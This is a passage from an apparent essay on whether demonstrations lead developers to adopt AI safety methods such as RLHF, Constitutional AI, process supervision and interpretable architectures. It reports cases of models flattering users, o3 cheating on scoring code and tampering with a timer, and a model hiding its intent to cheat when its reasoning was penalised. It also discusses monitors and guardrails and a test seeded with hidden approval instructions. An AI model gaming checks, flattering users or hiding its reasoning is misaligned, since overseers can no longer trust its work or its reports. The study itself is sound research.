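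The low risk of trying RLHF helped. A company that already had GPT-3 could spend under 2% more computing and keep the original model if the result disappointed. If each attempt had required a new model, the copying problem of 2019 might well have ended the project.

These papers fit the view that demonstrations matter, because each exposed a problem that the next could address. Poor agreement with labellers in 2019 led to better supervision in 2020, and good results on one task justified trying the method on hundreds.

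The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback is weaker evidence than it looks that demonstrations persuade developers. All four papers had authors at OpenAI, which also owned GPT-3 and made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022, a few weeks before the InstructGPT paper appeared. The people who acted on the evidence were colleagues of those who produced it, and the company had funded the research since before it had many results. Other developers could respond to both a published result and a visible product, so it is hard to say how much the published result mattered to them.

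### Training after pretraining since 2022

Developers now use many methods to adapt a model after it has learned to predict text, a stage they call post-training. Some have simplified RLHF. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, lists three alternatives. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization, dispenses with the separate reward model. It relies on the result that, with unlimited training, each reply's probability would grow in proportion to e^(r/β). Rearranging this gives the score in terms of the two models' probabilities:

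r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant that depends only on x

The constant cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put this expression into the comparison formula and train the language model directly on people's choices. Identity Policy Optimization also learns from pairs, but without assuming that a reward model explains the choices. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs only a label marking each reply as desirable or undesirable, which is easier to collect than a comparison.

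Developers have also changed where the feedback comes from. In Constitutional AI, a model does part of the labellers' work by comparing replies according to written principles. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so reinforcement learning needs no human preferences. Training with these automatic checks produced much of the improvement in "reasoning" models.

Even so, companies still buy human feedback in very large quantities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers the eleven months ending in April 2026. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, used about 33,000 prompts, though the chats may not all have produced comparisons.

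### What a preference does not measure

The four papers showed that RLHF gives people more of what they choose. The researchers also hoped it would help control AI systems more capable than the people supervising them, but none of the experiments tested this. Stiennon and colleagues noted that mistakes in summaries do little harm and that readers can find them by checking the original post, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler mistakes with worse consequences. Ouyang and colleagues said their approach did not address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

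If two models each write a report on the 30-page lease and a labeller has five minutes to choose between them, the labeller will probably pick the clearer and more confident one. If that report has the wrong notice period, the reward model learns to score clarity and confidence above getting the notice period right. More labellers would not help unless they read the lease, and a better reward model would only predict the mistaken choice more accurately.

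InstructGPT reduced only some of the harms that its developers could measure. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request it produced no less, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it produced much more. Tests of bias showed no significant improvement. The model usually followed instructions even if the result could do harm, because the contractors had put helpfulness first when they produced the training data.

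The researchers at one point asked labellers whether a reply was potentially harmful, but stopped because judging this from the text required too much guessing about how someone would use it. Dropping the question was reasonable for a study of customer requests, but it removed the measure closest to safety.

RLHF had a scaling curve for performance but none for its safety feature, so it did not meet the standard that an architecture needs both. Developers adopted it anyway. They may have treated the preference results as evidence of safety or wanted a more useful product, but the papers do not show which.

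People can prefer a model that gives them bad advice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and users in a trial had preferred it, as the method intends. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results.

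Rewards that come from programs have a similar weakness. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of software tasks. In one case, the model was supposed to write a faster program but instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer. No human preference was involved, but as with the copied summaries of 2019, the cause was probably that training had rewarded a high score regardless of how the model obtained it.

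By 2026 this had become a problem for safety tests too. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. A preference score has the same limitation, since a model can get full marks either by behaving well or by learning what testers like to see. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said by then that they were slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

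Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses how far alignment training can be relied on in the company's models of July 2026. It argues that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, citing Anthropic's experience with earlier models, the way it trained the new ones and its tests for misaligned behaviour. It also argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that other safeguards would limit the damage. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web noted.

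Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of this argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

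Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Nine years after the backflipping robot, these independent evaluators had read a leading developer's own safety case and still did not base their confidence mainly on how the developer had trained its models. The models had gone through many kinds of training, so the review does not test RLHF alone, and doubts about the evidence do not show that the training failed.

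Limited capability is also a reason for confidence only until models become more capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

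## Other safety ideas that were tested on working models

Other safety ideas provide evidence beyond the single case of RLHF. For each, we can ask whether anyone showed it working on a real language model and whether leading developers then used it. The cases where the two answers differ are the most useful.

### Constitutional AI

By 2022 Anthropic had used human feedback to train a model to be helpful and harmless. Its labellers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the model often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After one objectionable question, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The training's objectives were also hard to identify, because nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarise their combined effect.

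In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human judgements about helpfulness but replaced those about harm with a model's. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an app. The researchers then ask the same model to criticise its reply using one principle, picked at random, and to rewrite the reply. They do this four times in all, with different principles, and train a language model to imitate the rewritten replies.

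In the second stage, the new model writes two replies to each prompt, and a separate model reads both alongside a principle and chooses the less harmful. The researchers use its confidence as well as its choice. If it gives reply A a probability q of being better, the reward model's loss is

−q ln P(A over B) − (1 − q) ln P(B over A)

With q at 0.8, the loss is lowest when the reward model also gives A a probability of 80%. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 comparisons about harm in this way, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

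Crowdworkers talked with models of 52 billion parameters and made about 18,000 comparisons. At a given level of helpfulness, the new models were less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, and they were almost never evasive.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained an objection over replies that dodged the question. The rival model was trained on human judgements collected earlier, without that instruction, so it lost points for evasiveness that its own labellers had encouraged. New human labels might have closed some of the gap, but collecting them means hiring people again. A principle can be changed by rewriting a sentence, which the researchers did when too much training made the model preachy, with stock phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its replies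 to harmful prompts.

Bai and colleagues also measured how well models of different sizes could pick the better of two replies on 438 test questions. Larger models did better, so the part of the method that matters for safety seemed to improve with scale. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements.

Anthropic announced in 2023 that it trained its Claude models this way, and published their constitution. Feedback from models, which saves labour, has spread further than constitutions have. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward for its R1 model on 66,000 pairs of replies that another of its models had judged. It asked for each judgement four times, shuffling the order of the replies. DeepSeek used a standard judging prompt instead of a constitution, the part of the idea that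 was supposed to make the aims of training easy to read.

Constitutional AI fits the view that demonstrations matter, but as with RLHF, the first company to adopt it was the one that had run the experiments. The method also changed only one source of data in a process the company already used.

### Process supervision

Suppose a model has to find a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. It correctly writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then wrongly writes 5x = 6x − 7, and then gives the numerator as 14, which happens to be right. Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution because the answer is correct. Process supervision checks each step, so it catches the error in the second.

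The safety argument for process supervision is that it rewards reasoning that people endorse, while outcome supervision rewards any reasoning that leads to a good outcome. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested process supervision at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using models built on GPT-4. Labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of about 82%, but lowering one step to 20% reduces the score to about 17%.

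For each test problem, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. With process supervision, this solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a difficult benchmark. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision and notes that the labels took a lot of paid work. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the model could not have seen in training, it got 72.9% right with process supervision and 63.8% with outcome supervision.

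The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test on smaller models. They used the large step-checking model as the labeller, which made it practical to give both methods identical solutions. Feedback on steps gave better results at every amount of data they tried. An earlier study had found little difference on primary-school mathematics, and Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the study using less feedback.

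They said process supervision had a "negative alignment tax" because the safer method also performed better, and they hoped this would encourage adoption. If a good demonstration were enough to get a method adopted, process supervision should have become a standard way to train reasoning models.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct final answers and correct formatting, but not individual steps. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

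For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training algorithm compared each one's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 are correct and only correctness counts, each correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every step of a correct solution more likely, including any mistakes that didn't prevent a correct answer, which is the flaw process supervision was meant to remove.

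DeepSeek's researchers rejected learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether these judged answers or steps, because they had seen models learn to exploit them during long training. Retraining the reward models would also have required more computing power and complicated the process. The researchers also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model, which directly challenges the idea of rewarding only reasoning that people endorse.

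The results from OpenAI and DeepSeek are compatible. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions can make any particular solution at most 1,860 times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so it can much more easily produce strange solutions that the reward model overrates, as happened with OpenAI's summaries in 2020. The demonstration of process supervision was excellent, but it did not test the method in reinforcement learning, the use that mattered most to developers by 2025.

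DeepSeek's R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so for R1 the company added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the more readable reasoning.

Step-by-step checking is still used, but mainly after training. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a tool in which language models check each step of a mathematical solution against the problem and the steps already accepted. A financial question-answering system in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) checks the intermediate arithmetic and the source of each figure. Both could help users, but neither is evidence of what leading developers reward in training, and most of those developers rarely publish the details.

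### Networks built to be easier to interpret

Constitutional AI and process supervision change how a model is trained. Some researchers have instead changed the network itself to make its inner workings easier to understand, which is more like the architecture proposals.

A single neuron in an ordinary network may respond to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. A popular explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons and makes them share. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this at Anthropic by changing the function that a layer applies to its neurons:

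SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. The function multiplies each neuron's value by its share, so four neurons with the values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature held in one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, while one spread evenly as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The network therefore does better if an important feature has its own neuron.

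In blinded tests, people could quickly find a plausible explanation for 60% of the neurons, up from 35%. But on its own, the change made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Rescaling the values afterwards removed the loss. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this worked partly by amplifying the faint, spread-out features again, which would leave some features harder to find than before. The gain in readable neurons was also smaller in their largest models, which is a concern because a safety feature has to work at full scale.

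No leading developer is publicly known to use the function in a released model, although it barely reduced performance. Anthropic's own researchers soon concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break down a trained model's activity into more readable features. These work on ordinary models and require no change to the product. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons of ordinary language models already give as sparse a description as these autoencoders do, which is another reason special architectures may be less necessary than they seemed.

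At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. The researchers then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on 20 simple tasks. What remained was about 16 times smaller than what remained of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

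One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. In another task, the model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

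This is a much stronger test of understanding than a plausible label for a neuron, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of leading systems. They would rather use them to study ordinary models, or to explain a narrow but important behaviour such as deception. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

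The start-up Guide Labs has come closest to a usable product. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion parameters that can trace its output to concepts people understand. Before predicting a word, it rewrites its internal state h as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from about 33,000 labelled concepts, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine, u comes from concepts the model found itself, and ε is the remainder. Each possible word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it divides exactly into contributions from the three parts. If "olive" scores 5, a user might find that 3 came from Mediterranean cuisine, 1.5 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. The user could then turn Mediterranean cuisine down and run the model again.

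In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without this module over a thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that the module causes a small loss in performance that stays constant with scale, and all four of their measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. Of the projects in this group, theirs has come closest to producing the two scaling curves that a safety-motivated architecture needs.

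The trend is less certain than that conclusion suggests. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the small models do unusually badly and the improvement with scale looks steeper than it is. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this. Steerling-8B's actual prediction error was 2.72, slightly higher than their preferred forecast of 2.61. Training it took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a quarter of what GPT-3 needed in 2020, so nobody knows whether the loss stays small in a leading model.

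In a shorter account with the same title, Guide Labs (2026) compared Steerling-8B with six ordinary models that used about 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about a tenth below the average for the others. It scored higher than LLaMA 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), which fits Guide Labs' description of it as ahead of models with comparable budgets, but LLaDA 8B also used about twice as much computing power and averaged 61.8. LLaDA is arguably the closest match because both models generate text by filling in blanks, although differences in training data could explain some of the gap.

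One of the interpretability measures, the share of a word's score that comes from k and u together (ignoring signs), is also easy to misread. In the olive example this share is 90%, but labelled concepts account for only 60%. A high share therefore shows that predictions pass through the module, but does not show that people understand the concepts involved.

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The labelled concepts do contribute directly to the score, which answers part of the objection. But the direction labelled "Mediterranean cuisine" might also carry other information, and the layers that set how strongly it is activated are still a black box.

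Guide Labs uses Steerling-8B in its own platform, which *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presented as an invitation-only research preview. No leading developer has announced a model built this way, but less than a year has passed since the release, so this is little evidence of whether the demonstration will persuade anyone.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a highly capable system that is not an agent. In February 2025, he and several colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would have two main parts. One would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty as probabilities.

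Researchers at LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal to develop the idea, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own, and it could only answer questions. The researchers compare it to a scientific theory, which describes the world without preferring one outcome to another.

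Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) describes its first intended job, which is to act as a guardrail for agents like Anthropic's Claude. For each action a that an agent proposes in a situation s, the system would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if

P(harm | a, s) > τ

where τ is a limit that people set. If an agent wants to delete a company's old backups, the estimate is 2% and the limit is 0.1%, the agent has to stop. Setting the limit is difficult. Among a million harmless actions a day, blocking just 0.1% by mistake would cause 1,000 interruptions. A convincing demonstration would therefore have to report false alarms as well as missed harms.

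Even if the predictor has no goals, the people and systems that use it may. Someone could ask which sequence of actions would most probably cure a disease and give the answer to an agent to carry out. The danger would then lie in the plan, much as in Wei Dai's objection to bounded services. An agent trained alongside the guardrail might also learn to choose harmful actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, just as models learn to exploit reward models.

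In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that its Scientist AI design is safe. The same month, LawZero (2026) announced that it would train and evaluate core components using computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. As of November 2026, Scientist AI's components were still under development, and it had no working product that outsiders could compare with a language model.

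LawZero nevertheless started with $40 million from philanthropists. Like ARIA's support for Safeguarded AI, this shows that a proposal can attract substantial funding before it has a prototype, at least when a famous scientist or a government agency backs it. Developers' response to a successful product in 2027 would help show whether demonstrations lead to adoption. But even rapid adoption would not show that developers were willing to rebuild their systems around a new architecture, because a guardrail can be added to an existing agent.

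### Adoption before a demonstration

OpenAI may have adopted one safety idea for reasoning models before publishing evidence for it. When the company released o1-preview in September 2024, it said it would not train the model's hidden reasoning to comply with policies or please users. OpenAI hoped that people could monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which would work only if the model had no incentive to disguise its reasoning.

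OpenAI's researchers published a direct test the following March. They penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks, and found that it learned to hide the intention while continuing to cheat. The result supported the earlier decision and weakened the safety argument for process supervision, because rewarding steps that look acceptable might similarly teach a model to make its steps look acceptable.

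OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence in 2024, and it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the reasoning from users. The policy was also unusually easy to adopt, since it meant leaving out a kind of training. Company safety policies are another possible example, although they are rules for companies rather than ways of building AI. Anthropic's 2023 promise to tie its safeguards to tests of dangerous capabilities came before anyone could know how well such a promise would work.

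### Sorting the cases

| Idea | Shown on a language model? | Main cost | Use by leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Under 2% extra computing for GPT-3, plus labelling | Widespread |
| Constitutional AI | Yes | Little loss of helpfulness | Anthropic; others use feedback from models |
| Process supervision | Yes, for choosing among solutions | Expensive labels | DeepSeek rejected it; others disclose little |
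| Softmax linear units | Yes | Almost none after rescaling | None known |
| Weight-sparse networks | Yes, in small models | 100 to 1,000 times the computing | None known |
| Steerling-8B | Yes | Small, but uncertain at larger scale | None known |
| Scientist AI | Not yet | Unknown | None |
| Leaving reasoning untrained | Not publicly, when adopted | Unknown | OpenAI |
| CAIS, open agency, CoEm | No | Unknown | None |

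Softmax linear units are the best counterexample to the view that a good demonstration is enough to get developers to adopt a safety idea. They made models easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance, and the researchers worked for a company that cared about the result. A defender of the view could fairly reply that the demonstration was not good enough, because the benefit shrank in larger models and some features may have become harder to find. But if defenders can say this about every idea that developers ignored, the view can never be proved wrong.

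OpenAI's reasoning policy is the main evidence against the opposite view, that developers adopt nothing without a demonstration, but OpenAI may have had private evidence. These cases provide little evidence for or against the more modest claim that demonstrations make adoption more likely. There are ten ideas if we leave out the reasoning policy and count the three architecture proposals separately. Researchers had demonstrated six of them, and leading developers clearly adopted two, both from those six. If demonstration made no difference, the chance that both adopted ideas would be among the six would be 6/10 × 5/9, or one in three. Including the reasoning policy weakens the pattern further, because developers then adopted two of the six demonstrated ideas and one of the five others.

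Even these figures overstate what the sample can show, because it is not random. The ideas in it are famous, some of them because developers adopted them. Experiments that failed early are less likely to have led to a paper, so the list probably omits ideas that researchers tried and dropped.

How successful an idea appears also depends on how it is defined. The same idea spread widely if defined as "feedback from models", but much less if defined as "a short public constitution". Process supervision looks like a failure as a training reward and a modest success as a way to check finished work. Some ideas with no known users may also be in use, because developers keep many of their methods secret.

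A company's interest in using an idea may also lead to its demonstration. Testing an idea on a large model requires access to one, and companies are more likely to provide it for methods they already hope to use. Anthropic wanted a less evasive assistant before its researchers wrote the first constitution. In such a case the company's interest leads to both the demonstration and the adoption, so the two would occur together even if the published results persuaded nobody.

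## Comparing a system of parts with a single model

OpenAI could compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from. But a system of parts has no original version, so testers have to choose a model to compare it with, and that choice can decide the result.

In 2023 a forum post grouped open agency, CoEm and similar designs under the name "safety-first cognitive architectures". A cognitive architecture in this sense is a set of AI models, ordinary programs and sometimes people that together behave intelligently. In the workshop talk *Safety First Cognitive Architectures*, Brendon Wong described the safety-first kind as having goals, plans and actions that people can interpret and correct.

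The post argued that such systems could match or outperform less safe ones. A database, for instance, recalls a stored fact exactly, while a language model may garble it. The post's author had also worked briefly for a finance start-up that had to break its analysis into small pieces before GPT-4 could automate it effectively. But the post reported no test of this claim. One reader replied that systems with a clear structure might not work that well, and the author agreed that less safe designs could be more effective.

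### A fair test

Somebody could have tested the claim at the time. Take the lease-review process from the discussion of CoEm, in which models label clauses and copy out facts, ordinary code applies the rules, and a lawyer decides. A fair comparison with a single model might look like this:

1. Both systems use the same language model to review the same 500 leases, whose problems a panel of lawyers has already identified.
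2. Both get the same total computing and the same amount of the deciding lawyer's time.
3. Performance is the share of leases on which the final advice is right.
4. Safety is the share of attacks that fail. Fifty of the leases contain hidden instructions to approve them, because the process is supposed to limit what such instructions can achieve.
5. Testers repeat everything with a small, a medium and a large model, to see whether the differences in performance and safety change with scale.

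A system of parts and a single model are hard to test on equal budgets. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that can differ: tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) spent on thinking, total tokens, money, waiting time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No test can equalise all six at once, so testers should decide which to match before they see any results.

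An unequal test can still give a clear result if the system that used fewer tokens wins. Suppose the step-by-step process uses 20,000 tokens per lease and the single model uses 5,000. If the single model wins, the extra parts did not help on this task. If the process wins, the result is unclear, because the single model might also have done better with 20,000 tokens, for example by answering four times and keeping the most common answer.

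The budget should include human time, which *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) counts alongside the cost of models, computing and tools. The paper also recommends keeping the model family, tools, data and scoring fixed while the budget varies.

The test would have been inexpensive. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens. A ten-page lease is about 5,000 tokens, so excluding output, one pass through all 500 leases would have cost about $75, and fifty passes would have cost less than $4,000. The lawyer would probably have cost more, since six minutes per lease adds up to 50 hours for each system. With 500 leases, a difference of less than about four percentage points could easily be chance, but the test would have shown whether the process was roughly as good as a single model.

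Researchers now have better tools for the safety half of the comparison. *ORBIT* (2026) splits single agents into teams and provides harmful and harmless tasks for every scenario, so testers can measure how much performance falls when security improves. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tests single agents and teams with the same task format and the same automatic check on access to data and tools. Neither method depends on technology that was missing in 2023.

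### The alignment tax in computing power

A safer system may perform worse than a less safe one with the same budget. This loss is part of its alignment tax, and a scaling curve can convert it into an equivalent amount of compute.

Suppose a model's prediction error L falls with computing power C as

L = k × C^(−0.05)

where k is a constant, and suppose a safer design has an error 5% higher at every budget. To make up the difference, its developer has to multiply C by a factor f such that f^(−0.05) = 1/1.05. This gives f = 1.05^20, or about 2.65. A training run that would have cost $100 million now costs $265 million.

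Small increases in prediction error take a lot of computing to offset because the curve is so flat. Offsetting a 1% increase takes 22% more computing, and offsetting a 10% increase takes 6.7 times as much. This conversion applies only to prediction error. Recovering from a 5% drop in the share of correctly reviewed leases could take far more or far less computing than it suggests.

A system of parts may use an ordinary model and need no extra training. Every job then costs more to run, because planners, critics and auditors all read and write text. A developer pays for training once, but a system that needs 2.65 times as many tokens costs about 2.65 times as much to run for as long as anyone uses it. This makes it much less attractive than InstructGPT, which added only a small cost to training.

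### How errors accumulate

If each step of a job succeeds 98% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, a ten-step job succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98^10) and a hundred-step job about 13%.

Checking each step makes the system much more reliable. Suppose a checker catches 80% of mistakes and the system then retries the step once. A step now fails only if the first attempt goes wrong and either the checker misses the mistake or the retry also goes wrong. The probability of this is 0.02 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02), or about 0.4%. Ten steps then succeed about 96% of the time and a hundred steps about 65%. This assumes that a step that went wrong once is no more likely than any other to go wrong on the retry, which is often untrue.

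A system can also vote on each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model answer repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer it might give, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 0.98 and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about 8.5 times in a million. That error rate is low enough for a ten-step job, but a million-step job would still almost certainly fail. Raising k to 5 gives the million-step job a 99.6% chance of succeeding.

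Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models that attempted the whole puzzle usually succeeded with five or six disks, but their success rate fell sharply with more. The new system made all 1,048,575 moves needed for twenty disks correctly, using a fairly small model with no special training in reasoning. Each call to the model chose one move and included only the information needed for that move. The system also discarded badly formatted answers, since they are more likely to contain a wrong move.

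This is probably the most impressive result so far for a system of narrowly bounded parts, and its tiny steps are similar in spirit to those of CAIS and CoEm. But the researchers divided the puzzle into a million equally easy steps themselves, and lease review has no such ready-made list. They also acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle.

Voting also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *LEAD* (2026) describes this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with a few steps that are much harder than the rest. On those steps the model kept choosing the same wrong move, so more votes did not help. An open agency could have the same problem if its critics are copies of its planner.

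### Teams against single models

The best-known result in favour of teams comes from Anthropic's commercial research system, which the company described in June 2025. A lead agent plans a search and sends other agents to carry out parts of it at the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in the other roles did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone in internal tests. Willison, who had been sceptical of such systems, wrote that Anthropic's account had persuaded him.

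The team also used far more computing. Anthropic reported that it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance. The result shows that a team can be a good way to use a lot of computing on research, but it doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same amount.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single models with five kinds of team under equal limits on thinking tokens. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a prize-winning film went to school. With 1,000 tokens, the single models averaged 41.8% and the teams between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single models were still ahead, but the best kind of team trailed by only 0.3 percentage points. Teams did better than single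 models with 100 tokens, but that limit is too low for either to do any useful reasoning.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model has read, and M a message that one agent writes from C for another. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary of a lease cannot reveal more about the notice period than the lease itself does. The theorem gives the single model an advantage only if that model makes good use of everything it reads. When the researchers replaced 30% of the text with random words, the single model still did better, but when they replaced 70%, a team that worked in stages did better.

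Some of the apparent benefit of teams comes from taking several attempts at a question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine published studies includes one by Choi and colleagues in which a model answered 67.0% of questions correctly on its own and five copies of it answered 71.5% correctly after a debate. A simple vote among the five copies' answers from before the debate would have scored 74.7%, so the debate itself lowered accuracy.

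Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single models given several attempts or a matched budget, and did not outperform them in 74% of the comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures probably make teams look worse than a random selection of studies would. The figures also include data from Tran and Kiela, so they do not independently confirm that paper's result.

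*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent on the same 3,302 problems, running each three times, all with GPT-4.1. EvoAgent scored 79.7% overall, against 76.7% for the single agent, and used 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five designs scored lower overall than the single agent. ChatEval, a design based on discussion between roles, used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent. It scored higher on following detailed instructions (85.3% against 63.1%) but much lower on competition mathematics (4.4% against 48.9%).

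ChatEval did poorly partly because its discussion replaced correct answers with wrong ones. In a sample of 371 school mathematics problems, the discussion turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6 wrong ones. On GAIA, a separate test of research with web pages and files, the Jarvis design scored 46.7% to the single agent's 37.6% and used fewer tokens, though Fu and colleagues ran that test only once.

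Cost is a further obstacle to keeping roles separate. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model play every role of a team in turn, within a single conversation. It performed about as well as separate copies and cost less, because it did not have to process the shared text again for each role. This saving makes sense if only performance matters, but it also gives a company a reason to merge the critic and the auditor with the planner, which an open agency is supposed to keep separate. The saving applies only when every role uses the same model, because different models cannot share their processing in this way.

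### When division helps

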